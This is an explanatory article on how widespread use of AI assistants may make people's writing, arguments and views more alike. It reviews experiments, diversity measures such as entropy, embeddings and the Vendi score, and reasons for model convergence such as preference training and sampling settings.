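# Homogenisation of views and professional judgement through widespread AI use

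## What it means for AI use to make people's work and views more alike

Homogenisation, in research on artificial intelligence, is a fall in the variety of work, views or decisions across people, compared with what they would produce without a shared AI tool. It can happen even as each person's work improves. If an assistant repairs the weak paragraphs in a thousand essays, the essays may all be better but harder to tell apart. A teacher who reads only one of them cannot see this loss of variety, whereas a reader can find a fabricated citation (a reference to a work or legal case that does not exist) by checking a single document.

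The tools discussed here are AI assistants such as ChatGPT, which run on language models. A language model is a program that learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, and it writes by repeating that prediction. Its developers then train it further to follow requests and give answers that people rate highly. Two people who send similar prompts (the questions, instructions or drafts that users give the assistant) seldom get identical replies, because the model usually picks each word partly by chance, but their replies draw on the same underlying probabilities. Mass media also reach millions of people, but usually with the words of many different authors. Han (2026) points out in *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* that one model can supply millions of unrelated people with text made separately for each of them.

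In September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users. The number of distinct people may be lower. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, OpenAI has in the past counted accounts and browser cookies, so a person with two accounts could be counted twice.

### Better essays, less variety

Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, measured quality and variety in the same 1,375 essays, which students had written themselves on either car-free cities or the US Electoral College. They had a small OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, revise each essay. The simplest of their three prompts asked the model to improve the essay and keep its topic and general direction. A larger model, GPT-5, then scored the originals and the revisions.

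After revision, average quality rose from 2.69 to 4.55 on a six-point scale. The variance (a measure of spread) in scores for cohesion, or how well the sentences and paragraphs connect, fell by 78%. Before revision, the least cohesive third of the texts averaged 2.09 out of 5 for cohesion and the most cohesive third averaged 3.49. Afterwards, they averaged 4.07 and 4.12.

That is hard to call a loss, since few teachers would want the fragmented paragraphs back. The change in originality of structure is less clearly harmless. The 34 essays that departed most from the standard template fell from an average of 2.86 to 2.05, while the most formulaic ones rose from 1.00 to 1.72, so the model pulled both groups towards the middle.

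Other scores, for the number of viewpoints in an essay and how well the writer integrated them, became about 30% more varied. This is limited evidence of diversity, because the scores don't measure which viewpoints an essay contains. If the model had added the same counterargument to half the essays, the scores would have become more varied even as the arguments grew more alike. The effect on variety also depended on the prompt. Variance in depth of argument fell by 47% under the plain request, but rose by 89% when the prompt asked for a stronger argument structure with counterarguments and rebuttals.

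The researchers, rather than the students, sent the essays to the model and kept whatever came back, so the experiment measures what happens when writers accept every change. The quality gain may also be overstated, since automated scorers tend to favour machine-written text, as Inoshita and colleagues acknowledge. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) cites an experiment by Doshi and Hauser that found the same basic contrast when people did the writing. Those who received ideas from AI wrote stories that readers judged individually more creative, but the stories resembled each other more.

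### The comparison behind the definition

Homogenisation is a property of a collection, so one writer's prose becoming bland does not amount to it. One writer's range can even widen while the group's shrinks. Inoshita and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which ChatGPT users each came up with more ideas, but their ideas overlapped more with one another's because the model had given everyone similar suggestions.

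The definition also needs a baseline, which is what the same people would have done on the same task without AI. Their work would already have been alike to some degree. Students who answer one essay question from the same readings will sound somewhat alike, and a hospital that already uses a standard discharge form has little variety of layout left to lose. Nakayashiki and Watanabe raise this problem with most existing research, where the human comparison group consists of people whom researchers have recruited, instructed and paid. Instructions make people more alike, so the measured gap between human and AI-assisted variety depends partly on how tightly the researchers instructed the humans.

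### Style, argument, opinion and decision

Suppose a hundred lawyers each advise a client on whether a lease allows subletting. If they all use the same AI assistant, their letters might become more alike in style, with the same phrases and layout. The letters might also become more alike in substance, relying on the same interpretation of the clause. The lawyers might come to share the same opinions about what tenants deserve, and could still hold them after the letters are sent. And they might all tell their clients to go ahead, which is a professional decision with consequences for someone else.

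Any of these can narrow without the others. A hundred letters can be identical in prose but split evenly on what the clause means, or differ in style but all rest on one reading. A program that compares only wording would rate the second set as varied. A lawyer can also send AI-drafted advice that they don't believe.

In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) compared the style and substance of code publicly entered in contests on Kaggle, a site where programmers compete on the same well-defined problem. The literal text of the entries has grown more alike since ChatGPT's release, but he found no comparable narrowing in the approaches contestants took. His most striking example of the similarity in text is the random seed, an arbitrary number that makes a program's chance steps repeatable. Programmers already liked the number 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel, and by May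 2026 it appeared in 91.9% of the entries that set a seed.

Burtch explains the difference by delegation, which means leaving a choice to the model instead of specifying it. If a contestant tells the assistant which algorithm to use but does not specify the seed, the model uses its default answer, the one it tends to give when a choice is open. On this account, only the delegated choices converge, but these can include matters of substance. Someone who wants a bug fixed and does not care how has delegated the method as well, and so has a user who thinks the model knows better. Kaggle also rewards contestants for standing out, an incentive that a lawyer writing a routine letter does not have.

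The seed is harmless, but the same pattern can carry risk. Telling one developer to use a sound piece of shared software is good advice, but telling every developer to use it creates a single point of failure. When the pattern affects decisions, it can harm particular people. Burtch gives the case of employers or lenders who rely on one shared model, so that a distortion in it repeats across all of them. When employers judge separately, an applicant misjudged by one can apply to the next, but with a shared model the applicant may meet the same mistake there.

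### From similar answers to a less varied collection

AI use homogenises work or views only if three conditions are met. First, models must give similar answers to the people who consult them. Those people must then adopt the answers in their writing or thinking. Finally, adoption must be wide enough to make the set of work or views being compared less varied than it would be without AI.

The most direct evidence is about how similar the models are to each other. Nakayashiki and Watanabe had models rank the sentences of web documents by importance and compared the results with passages that ordinary readers had highlighted for their own purposes. On a typical document of 70 sentences, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, which come from rival companies, each picked 14 sentences and had 8.7 in common, while two readers had 4.1 in common. Much of this overlap is due to the sentences' position and length.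 With that removed, the models still shared 2.8 sentences and the readers 0.6. This pair of models was unusually close, but the median pair still agreed 2.3 times as much as two readers did.

However, nobody in that study used the rankings for anything, so it did not examine what users do with similar suggestions. Users phrase their prompts differently, ask again, and cut, rewrite or ignore the suggestions. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of similarity in models' answers to open-ended questions, states only that convergence among models "may propagate into human expression".

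Han reports an experiment in which people adopted a particular word from a conversation with an AI and kept using it afterwards. But people also react against words they recognise as typical of AI. The word "delve", which ChatGPT used often at first, became more common in speech after the product's release and then declined in several categories of podcast. By then listeners had begun to associate the word with AI, but newer models had also begun to use it less, so the cause of the decline remains unclear.

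A new form can spread and still leave a collection more varied than before, which is Han's main reason for separating the spread of a form from convergence. If 98 writers in a hundred say "examine" and two say "delve into", a shift to fifty of each makes "delve into" more common and the writing more varied. The writers would end up as uniform as they started only if "delve into" kept spreading until nearly all of them used it. Readers cannot tell which of these is happening from a graph of one word rising; they also need a count of the alternatives.

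Breadth of use matters more than one might expect, because similarity is a relation between pairs. If one lawyer in ten uses the assistant, and use is random, only about one pair of letters in a hundred comes from two users. If half use it, about one pair in four does. The relevant measure is the share of letters, essays or diagnoses in which the model made the choice. That share cannot be inferred from ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, since someone who asks it only for recipes does not make legal advice more alike.

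The effect could also reach beyond direct use. Models' output can enter the training data for later models. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) describes a loop in which authors adapt to models, and models adapt in turn to authors whom earlier models influenced. People who never use an assistant may also feel pressure to sound like those who do. Zhivar Sourati, a psychology and computer science researcher, suggests this in an interview with his university, Grimmett's *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, where he says that the common way of speaking would come to seem "more credible or socially acceptable". Both routes are plausible, but neither has the kind of evidence that exists for the similarity of models.

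### The claim that language, perspective and reasoning are all narrowing

In *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) state the worry most broadly. They argue that language models are standardising how people write, what perspectives they take and how they reason, and that this threatens the variety groups depend on to solve problems. Models learn the most frequent patterns in text that over-represents wealthy, Western and English-speaking people, and further training strengthens this tendency. Hundreds of millions of people then adopt the results. *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published the paper as an opinion article, which draws together studies from several fields and contains no new experiment.

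Those studies address different parts of the sequence. Much of the evidence on perspective comes from testing models alone. For instance, a thousand runs of GPT-3.5 on questionnaires about values gave far less varied answers than people from different cultures do. The article also cites an experiment on users, in which people wrote about social media with an assistant that researchers had set up to favour or oppose it. Participants adopted the assistant's stance, and their own opinions shifted afterwards. This is good evidence that a slanted model can change people's opinions, but the design cannot test whether ordinary assistants push their users in one common direction.

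The evidence falls further short of the claim about reasoning. Sourati and colleagues show that models' reasoning clusters around typical patterns and that people who brainstorm with ChatGPT produce more similar ideas, but similar ideas don't establish a shared method of thinking. They also say that the field lacks studies following people's reasoning over years of use. The case for language is the strongest of the three because its evidence includes published text. An earlier study led by Sourati, which Burtch cites, found that writing style had become less varied across social media, news and scientific writing since ChatGPT appeared.

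They also grant that variety has drawbacks. People with too little in common struggle to coordinate, and a standard language can shield speakers of a low-status dialect from prejudice. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* compares the degree of conformity that is best for each author with the degree that is best for everyone. The two can differ because the author benefits from smoother prose, while the loss of variety affects all readers and writers. A job applicant has good reason to let an assistant polish a cover letter whatever the other applicants do, even if the employer then cannot tell the letters apart.

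## How variety across people is measured

Suppose ten lawyers read an ambiguous clause in a lease. Four choose one reading, three another, two a third, and one a fourth. They then adopt the same AI assistant and read the clause again. Now eight hold the most popular reading, two other readings have one supporter each, and the fourth has none. The group is less varied than before, but how much less depends on the measure.

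The number of different readings falls from four to three. That count misses most of the change, because a split of 4, 3, 3 and 0 would also give three.

### Views that fall into categories

One better measure is the chance that two lawyers differ. Pick a lawyer at random, return them to the group, and pick again. The chance that both picks land on a particular reading is that reading's share of the group, squared. Before the assistant, these squares add up to 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30, so the two picks differ with probability 0.70. Afterwards the sum is 0.66 and the probability of a difference is 0.34. (If the two picks must be different people, the figures are 0.78 and 0.38. The gap disappears in large groups, but with ten people it matters which version a study reports.)

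Entropy is calculated from the same shares by multiplying each share p by its natural logarithm, adding up the results and reversing the sign: H = −Σ p ln p. It can be understood as the average surprise at learning which reading a lawyer holds. Entropy is zero when everyone agrees and highest when the readings are equally common. Here it falls from 1.28 to 0.64.

An entropy value such as 0.64 is hard to interpret, so researchers often convert entropy into exp(H), the effective number of views. This is the number of equally common views that would give the same entropy. Here, it falls from about 3.6 to 1.9. The measure comes from ecology, where it gives the effective number of species. Its main advantage, as Friedman and Dieng (2022) explain in *The Vendi Score*, is that it doubles each time a group goes from an even split between two views to four, then eight. The chance that two people differ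 goes from 0.50 to 0.75 to 0.875 over the same steps, so it hardly changes once a group is already varied.

An effective number of 1.9 could suggest two camps of similar size, although eight of the ten lawyers now agree, so it is safer to report the share of the most common view as well. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, met this problem when they asked 15 models for metaphors about time. Among the replies that gave only one metaphor, the effective number was 1.86, but 85% compared time to a river and no other comparison was nearly as common. The effective number also depends on how researchers sort the answers. It was 6.23 when replies that offered several metaphors were included.

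Small samples tend to miss rare views, which makes a population look less varied than it is. If one lawyer in ten across the profession holds the fourth reading, about 35% of random groups of ten will contain nobody who holds it, so its disappearance from our group could be chance. Comparing 50 AI users with 500 non-users would therefore exaggerate homogenisation unless the researchers adjusted for the difference in sample size.

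These figures do not depend on which reading became the most common. They would be the same if the assistant had drawn eight lawyers to the reading that only one of them held before.

### Numerical judgements

If the lawyers instead estimate the damages a court would award, their answers have no natural categories, and the usual measure is variance. This is the average squared distance between each estimate and the mean. Variance is also half the average squared difference between two randomly picked estimates, so it too is a comparison of pairs.

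*The Variance Paradox* (Ghafouri, 2025) treats variance and entropy as formally distinct dimensions of diversity. Five estimates of £10,000 and five of £90,000 have a large variance but low entropy, because there are only two distinct answers. Ten different estimates between £46,000 and £55,000 have a much smaller variance but higher entropy. Which group is more varied depends on whether the size of a disagreement matters, as it usually does with money.

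The variance of scores on a fixed scale can fall without the essays becoming more alike. If an assistant lifts most essays close to the top mark, the scores have less room to spread.

### Turning texts into numbers

Researchers seldom have essays and letters already sorted by view, so they need a way to compare whole texts. The oldest method is to count how often each word in the vocabulary appears in a text and list the counts as a vector. The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product (multiply matching entries and add up) divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when two texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 when they have no words in common.

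Comparing the word counts of two texts by cosine similarity is a good way to measure how similar their wording is, but a poor way to measure how similar their substance is. "The tenant may sublet the flat" and "The tenant may not sublet the flat" have a cosine similarity of 0.94, although they give opposite advice. "Nothing stops a lessee from renting rooms out" has a similarity of 0 to the first sentence, although it gives much the same advice.

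An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text. Developers train the model so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together, even when their wording differs. For example, "tenant" and "lessee" should be near each other. The pairwise distance of a collection is usually one minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, averaged over every pair of texts.

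Pairwise distance is the most common embedding measure of diversity, but not the best one. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 measures on collections of Wikipedia sentences. They controlled each collection's diversity by varying the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread over them, and how far apart the topics were. Pairwise distance often ranked the collections' diversity in the wrong order, and several alternatives did better on all three tests. The results depended partly on the embedding model, and the tests used single sentences, so the ranking of measures might differ for whole essays.

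One of the better alternatives is the Vendi score, which extends the effective number to items without categories. Friedman and Dieng define it in four steps:

1. Make a table of the similarity between every two items, with 1 for an item compared with itself.
2. Divide every entry by the number of items.
3. Find the table's eigenvalues, which give the share of the collection that lies along each independent direction of variation. These shares add up to one.
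4. Put them into the entropy formula in place of p, and take exp(H).

The Vendi score is also known as the effective rank of the similarity table. If the four readings of the lease have nothing in common, the eigenvalues are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the score is 3.6 as before. If the two most popular readings have a similarity of 0.5, perhaps because both allow subletting and differ only on whether the landlord must be told, the score drops to about 3.3. An ordinary effective number would still be 3.6, because it doesn't take similarity into account.

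The Vendi score cannot exceed the number of items, so collections of different sizes are again hard to compare. Any fault in the similarity figures used to calculate the score also affects the result.

### What similarity scores pick up besides shared ideas

Embeddings handle synonyms much better than disagreement. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares a long sentence about the possible funding of Fulbright grants with a version that differs only in saying that funding "may very well be" available. The cosine similarity between the two is 0.96. When one of them is negated, it rises to 0.98.

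Embedding models can also confuse whole arguments for a claim with arguments against it. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, tested three models on finding arguments for or against a claim. Even with the best model, 39.7% of the retrieved arguments were on the right topic but the wrong side. Extra training cut that to 2% on similar material, but more of the retrieved arguments were then about the wrong topic. A program that compares ordinary embeddings could therefore rate ten opinions about a lease as almost unanimous when they are evenly split.

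A shared topic also raises the baseline similarity between texts. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), participants wrote about a short story, some with an AI suggestion on screen. The researchers compared every response with that suggestion and expected even responses from people who had not seen it to be very similar to it, because everyone was discussing the same story.

Text length is a less obvious problem, and probably a more damaging one. Liu had found in an earlier study that conservative comments on Reddit became more alike, relative to their previous trend, after December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release. Liu and Shu (2026) re-examined this result in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*. They cut the same 20,000 comments to different lengths and found that average similarity rose from 0.904 at ten words to 0.968 at 150 words, an increase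 eight times the supposed effect of the AI era. The conservative comments had been getting shorter until 2022, which made them less similar. When they stopped getting shorter, their similarity stopped falling, and Liu had originally interpreted this as a break in the trend.

To check whether comment length could explain the reported difference between conservatives and liberals, the researchers replaced each comment with a random one of about the same length, whatever its topic, author or date. This placebo reproduced 81% of the difference. When they compared only comments of similar length, the difference was no longer statistically significant with any of their three embedding models.

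Length affects some embedding models more than others, and scores from one of the three barely changed in the cutting test. Length can also distort simpler measures. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) recommends compressing a collection with an ordinary zip program, since repetitive text shrinks more. By that test, full news articles were more repetitive than short summaries, though people had written both. Length may also affect the scores that Inoshita and colleagues gave to student essays. The prompt that increased the variance in depth of argument also made the average essay 61% longer, which gives essays more room to differ in how far they develop their reasoning.

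Embedding similarity also largely misses differences in format, which readers notice. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, had people rate 90 pairs of AI replies for similarity of meaning and of form. Of everything the researchers measured, the use of lists was most closely related to the ratings of form. Embedding similarity correlated only moderately with the ratings of meaning (0.42, where 1 is perfect) and not significantly with those of form. Matching the replies sentence by sentence gave a higher correlation with the ratings of meaning (0.61). One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.85, but the raters gave it two out of five for overall similarity.

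A single similarity score is hard to interpret because it may rise when people make the same arguments or when they write about the same news at greater length. Measuring wording and substance separately, as Burtch did with code, at least shows which has changed.

### Using an AI model as the judge

A person can read two letters and judge whether they reach the same conclusion, but a hundred letters make 4,950 pairs. Some studies therefore have a language model label the arguments or rate how similar the letters are. Others use a more specialised program that checks whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) calls the variety measured this way logical diversity. This measure is closer to what matters in the lease example, but it is not suited to detecting when people keep returning to the same themes.

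AI judges can agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) reports 89.9% agreement between an AI judge and human annotators on 100 samples, compared with 91.6% among the humans. The humans agreed less about genre, tone and style than about quality, so their answers are not a very firm standard for checking the judge on diversity.

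High average agreement can also hide automated scorers' tendency to favour machine-written text, which researchers could mistake for an effect of AI assistance. Inoshita and colleagues cite evidence that GPT-4 gives higher scores to text that is more predictable to it. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), AI judges scored identical texts under filenames containing either a person's name or a model's. The effect of the label depended on the text, so no single correction would remove it. Researchers can easily hide the labels, but hiding the style of the prose is much harder. The best check is to have people rate samples written with and without AI assistance and see whether the AI judge makes the same errors in both.

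### What different study designs can show

The cheapest studies compare models' answers with human texts. Researchers can ask many models the same question thousands of times to measure how varied the unedited answers are. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) describes one such study by Wenger and Kenett, who found that models' responses to standard creativity tasks were much more alike than people's, even after controlling for the structure of the responses.

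The comparison depends on a suitable baseline. *Artificial Hivemind* compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which naturally have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead examined pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, and between 20% and 32% of them still passed the *Artificial Hivemind* similarity threshold of 0.8. The original study's pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but nobody can tell whether that amount is unusual without human answers to the same prompts. Even a perfect baseline would not show how much people's views vary, because the design includes no users.

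In randomised experiments, researchers give some participants access to AI at random and withhold it from the rest, so the groups should otherwise be alike. If the AI group's texts are then more similar to one another than the other group's, by more than chance would explain, AI access caused the difference. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) also measured how similar participants' outlines were before anyone had AI, and subtracted any existing difference between the groups.

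A randomised experiment can give the right result even with a poor measure of similarity. Liu and Shu reanalysed the stories from Doshi and Hauser's experiment with three embedding models, including one that had given Liu misleading results on Reddit data, and the AI-assisted stories were more alike with all three. But a popular correction, which subtracts the average embedding and rescales what is left, reversed the result with all three. The AI-assisted stories were closer to the average, so the rescaling magnified the small differences between them. The AI-assisted stories were also 10–17% longer, which randomisation does not prevent. When Liu and Shu controlled for length with the weakest embedding model, the increase in similarity was smaller and fell just short of statistical significance.

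An experiment of this kind usually lasts for one task, with one assistant and a question the researchers chose. It cannot show what happens when people choose their own tools and when to use them, or when they read each other's AI-assisted work for years. It also provides less data than the number of comparisons suggests. A group of 100 people yields 4,950 pairs of texts, but each text appears in 99 of them, so the pairs are not independent observations and one unusual text can shift the average.

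Before-and-after studies follow real publications or forums across the release of ChatGPT, often with millions of texts. Unlike experiments, they can show that a collection people actually read has become less varied. It is hard to tell whether AI is the cause, because much else changes over the same years. Liu and Shu found that Reddit comments became more alike in weeks of major political news, with the largest jump in the liberal forum in the week of 7 October 2023. The writers also change, and in the conservative forum, people who first posted after December 2022 wrote 73% of the later comments.

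A comparison group can help if AI affected it less but it otherwise changed in the same way. Liu and Shu compared technical question-and-answer sites, where ChatGPT is an obvious substitute, with sites about subjects such as history and travel. Raw similarity rose on the two largest technical sites, but answers there had also become longer, and the length placebo produced an even larger rise. Liu and Shu also reviewed 12 studies over time and could not confirm that any had adjusted its similarity scores for length.

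## Why AI models give similar answers

A program can check whether one-word answers match without using embeddings, and length cannot distort the result. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) put 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only.", to 105 language models, up to eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the answers to the tree prompt. When the models were asked to pick any word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". For 28 of the 96 prompts, a single answer made up at least 80% of the total.

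People's answers vary more than models' answers. In surveys of US undergraduates from around 2004, 31% named oak first when listing trees. Across the 20 categories that appear in both the surveys and the census, the most common answer made up 36% of the students' first responses and 69% of the models' answers. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories, though the comparison is rough because the students wrote lists and the models gave one word.

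### Repetition within a model and agreement between models

A model is repetitive if it keeps giving the same answer to the same question, and models agree if different ones give the same answer. Claude Fable 5 named gouda in all eight of its replies about cheese, while other models favoured cheddar, so on that question it was repetitive but did not agree with the rest. If a hundred lawyers all use the same repetitive assistant, they can get more varied answers by dividing themselves among several assistants, unless those assistants agree.

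In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues measured how similar a model's answers are to one another and to other models' answers. They collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a request had an average embedding similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from rival companies, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a phone case. But Schaeffer and colleagues showed that much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same request, and *Artificial Hivemind* had no human answers for comparison.

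In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave three standard creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people, and based their main comparison on seven models from different companies. One test asks for unusual uses of an object such as a fork. The models' answers were individually about as original as people's, but two models' lists were more alike than two people's, with an average embedding distance of 0.46 compared with 0.74. When the researchers kept only one-word uses, to remove differences in phrasing, the gap narrowed to 0.71 for models and 0.85 for people. Five models from Meta's Llama family were hardly more alike than models from rival companies, so a user who changes supplier may gain little variety.

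The students and Wenger and Kenett's participants were all following instructions. Nakayashiki and Watanabe compared models' choices with the highlights of readers who were not, and most pairs of the 18 models still agreed more than two readers did. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 agreed with each other twice as much as two answers from GPT-4o did.

The models agreed with each other more than readers did, but the size of the gap depends on the procedure. The researchers used each model's top choices but a random selection of each reader's highlights, since readers do not rank them. When they also selected randomly from the models' choices, agreement between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 fell from about five times the agreement between readers to about three times. The models had also been told to look for important sentences, while the readers had not. Still, no model agreed with readers detectably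 more than readers agreed with each other, so the models' extra agreement does not come from being better at predicting what readers would highlight.

### Shared training text

Language models probably get their initial training text largely from the same sources. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* points to collections derived from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Parikh found signs of this early influence in three families of open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. Before any later training, these models ranked the census's most common answer first among the leading candidates in 56–68% of categories, compared with the 17% expected by chance.

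A word's frequency in text does not fully explain how often models choose it. "Carrot" made up 92% of 828 answers about vegetables and "potato" only 4 answers, although "potato" is more common in text. Sometimes the shared answer is an old human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the models' most common metaphor for time, a river, goes back to Heraclitus, so the models may be reproducing the habit faithfully rather than exaggerating it.

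### How preference training narrows a choice

Preference training adjusts a model towards answers that human or automated raters score highly. The standard method looks for the probabilities p that make this quantity as large as possible:

Σ p(a) r(a) − β Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/p0(a))

Here a is one possible answer to a prompt, p0(a) is its probability before preference training, and p(a) is its probability afterwards. The reward r(a) measures how much raters like the answer, so the first sum is the average reward. The second sum, the KL divergence, measures how far the probabilities have moved from their starting values, and β sets the penalty for moving them.

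*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution with calculus. Setting the derivative for each answer to zero gives ln p(a) = ln p0(a) + r(a)/β + a constant. Taking exponentials of both sides gives the standard formula:

p(a) ∝ p0(a) exp(r(a)/β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Each answer's final probability is the right-hand side for that answer divided by the total across all answers.

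Suppose that before preference training, a model interprets an ambiguous lease as allowing subletting in 60% of its answers and as forbidding it in 40%. Raters slightly prefer the first reading, so its reward is 0.2 higher. If β is 0.1, the formula multiplies the odds of that reading by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. Odds of 1.5 to 1 become about 11 to 1, and the 60/40 split becomes about 92/8. The effective number of views falls from nearly 2 to about 1.3.

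A small preference has this much effect because β is small. Doubling β to 0.2 would give 80/20, and halving it to 0.05 would give 99/1. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if an answer has some probability at the start, that probability never falls to exactly zero, and describes this as avoiding collapse. Users might still almost never see the answer, since with β at 0.02 the less popular reading would appear about once in 33,000 replies.

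If the raters liked both readings equally, the formula would leave the split at 60/40. But it would also leave a good answer that began at 1% far behind an equally good one that began at 90%. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that we should expect this kind of training to reduce diversity when it works correctly.

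### Raters who favour familiar answers

Raters may also create the reward gap by preferring what is familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and argue that it is a major cause of lost diversity. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), raters tend to favour the answers that an untuned model is more likely to give, even when the alternatives are equally correct. More ratings would not help, because they would only measure the same preference more precisely.

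Under the formula, raters' preference for familiar answers strengthens the model's existing lean. If the two readings of the lease are equally good but raters add a familiarity bonus of 0.1 × ln p0(a), training with β at 0.1 squares each starting probability before rescaling. A 60/40 split between them then becomes 69/31.

Developers usually train a separate reward model to predict people's ratings, which can introduce further errors. In *Artificial Hivemind*, 25 people rated each answer. Reward models' scores matched the average human rating less closely for answers that people considered similarly good. Training with a reward model could therefore lead a language model to favour one of two answers that people like equally.

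Supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers, may matter more than preference training. Parikh followed OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, through both stages. The share of its replies that matched the census's most common answer rose from 23% to 54% with supervised fine-tuning, then only to 58% with preference training. Part of the first increase came from the model learning to answer questions instead of continuing the text. But the specific answer "serendipity" also emerged at that stage. It appeared in none of the untuned model's 199 replies, made up 14% of replies after supervised fine-tuning, and became rarer after preference training.

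These results come from one-word answers and a few open models, so preference training could matter more for essays or in commercial assistants. Later training also doesn't always narrow a model's answers. DeepSeek built its v3-0324 and v3.2 models on the same base, but v3-0324 gave eight identical replies in 35 of the census's 96 categories, while v3.2 did so in only seven.

### Other models' output and sampling settings

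If several companies train their models on output from the same model, its default answers can spread to all of their products. *Artificial Hivemind* suggests this as one possible reason why different companies' models agree, but the companies disclose too little about their training data for anyone to test it properly. One small clue is that the open data behind OLMo includes examples of a made-up tool that returns random words, most often "serendipity".

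Sampling settings determine how a program chooses among a model's probabilities. With the best-known setting, temperature, the program raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results. At a temperature of 0.5, a 92/8 split becomes 99/1, and at 2 it becomes 77/23. Another common setting, top-p, keeps the most likely words until their probabilities reach a chosen total and discards the rest. With top-p at 0.9, the program would discard the 8% option if the choice came down to one word. *Artificial Hivemind* used that setting, so some of the repetition it found may come from the sampling.

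Higher temperatures eventually produce incoherent text, and users often cannot change the temperature. In the census, 47 of the 105 models did not respond to a temperature of zero, including every Claude model and every GPT model since GPT-5. Models also tend to give more conventional answers when they reason first. This was true of 22 of 25 models that allow users to switch reasoning off.

### Whether newer models differ

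*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. On the unusual-uses test, the average distance between models from different companies fell from about 0.50 in the earliest group to below 0.40 in the latest. On the requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, it fell only from 0.34 to just above 0.32. The researchers did not control for answer length, so longer answers from newer models could explain some of the decline.

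The census does not have this problem, and its trend is less regular. Later GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models gave more conventional answers than earlier ones. Claude models followed the same pattern up to Opus 4.5, the most conventional of all 105 models, but several Claude 5 models then gave less conventional answers. Parikh found no significant overall trend after separating small models from large ones. Nakayashiki and Watanabe found much more agreement between pairs of 2026 models than between pairs of 2024 models, but their newer group also contained more leading commercial systems. Newer models may well be more alike, but the evidence does not show a steady trend across companies.

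### When models write arguments

Naming a tree takes no reasoning, so the census provides little evidence about the substance of longer answers. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,039 human essays with essays by five models: GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and MiniMax. The human essays were short pieces from 195 debates in a New York Times series, in which invited writers answered the same question.

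Each model received only the question and wrote as many separate essays as there were human writers. The researchers then chose one representative main argument for each model. An AI judge decided whether each pair of arguments in a debate substantially overlapped. On a sample of 100 pairs, the judge agreed with each of two human annotators 93% of the time.

An argument is unique if it overlaps with no other in its group. Larger groups offer more chances of a match, so the researchers calculated the share that would be unique in a random sample of m arguments:

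U = (1/n) Σ C(n − 1 − dᵢ, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1)

Here n is the number of arguments in the group, dᵢ is the number of other arguments that overlap with argument i, and C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y items from x. The fraction is the chance that a sample containing argument i includes none of the arguments that overlap with it. With nine writers and samples of five, an argument that one other writer shares counts as C(7, 4)/C(8, 4) = 35/70, or one half.

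By this measure, 65.3% of the human arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued for keeping basic hygiene but giving up the pursuit of sterility. Two of the nine human writers made a similar case, while others wrote about advertising, religious purification and the need for control in suburban life. Most of the models' arguments (77%) overlapped with at least one human argument in the same debate, but they covered only part of the human range.

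The researchers then asked each model for a set of essays that differed as much as possible. The unique rate within a set rose to between 45% for GPT and 82% for Gemini, but a typical model still covered only about half of the distinct human arguments. All five models together covered 73.9%. They covered nearly every argument that several people had made, but 67.8% of those that only one person had made. About 40–52% of the arguments in the varied sets did not match any human writer's. Some of these may have been good, but the study did not measure quality.

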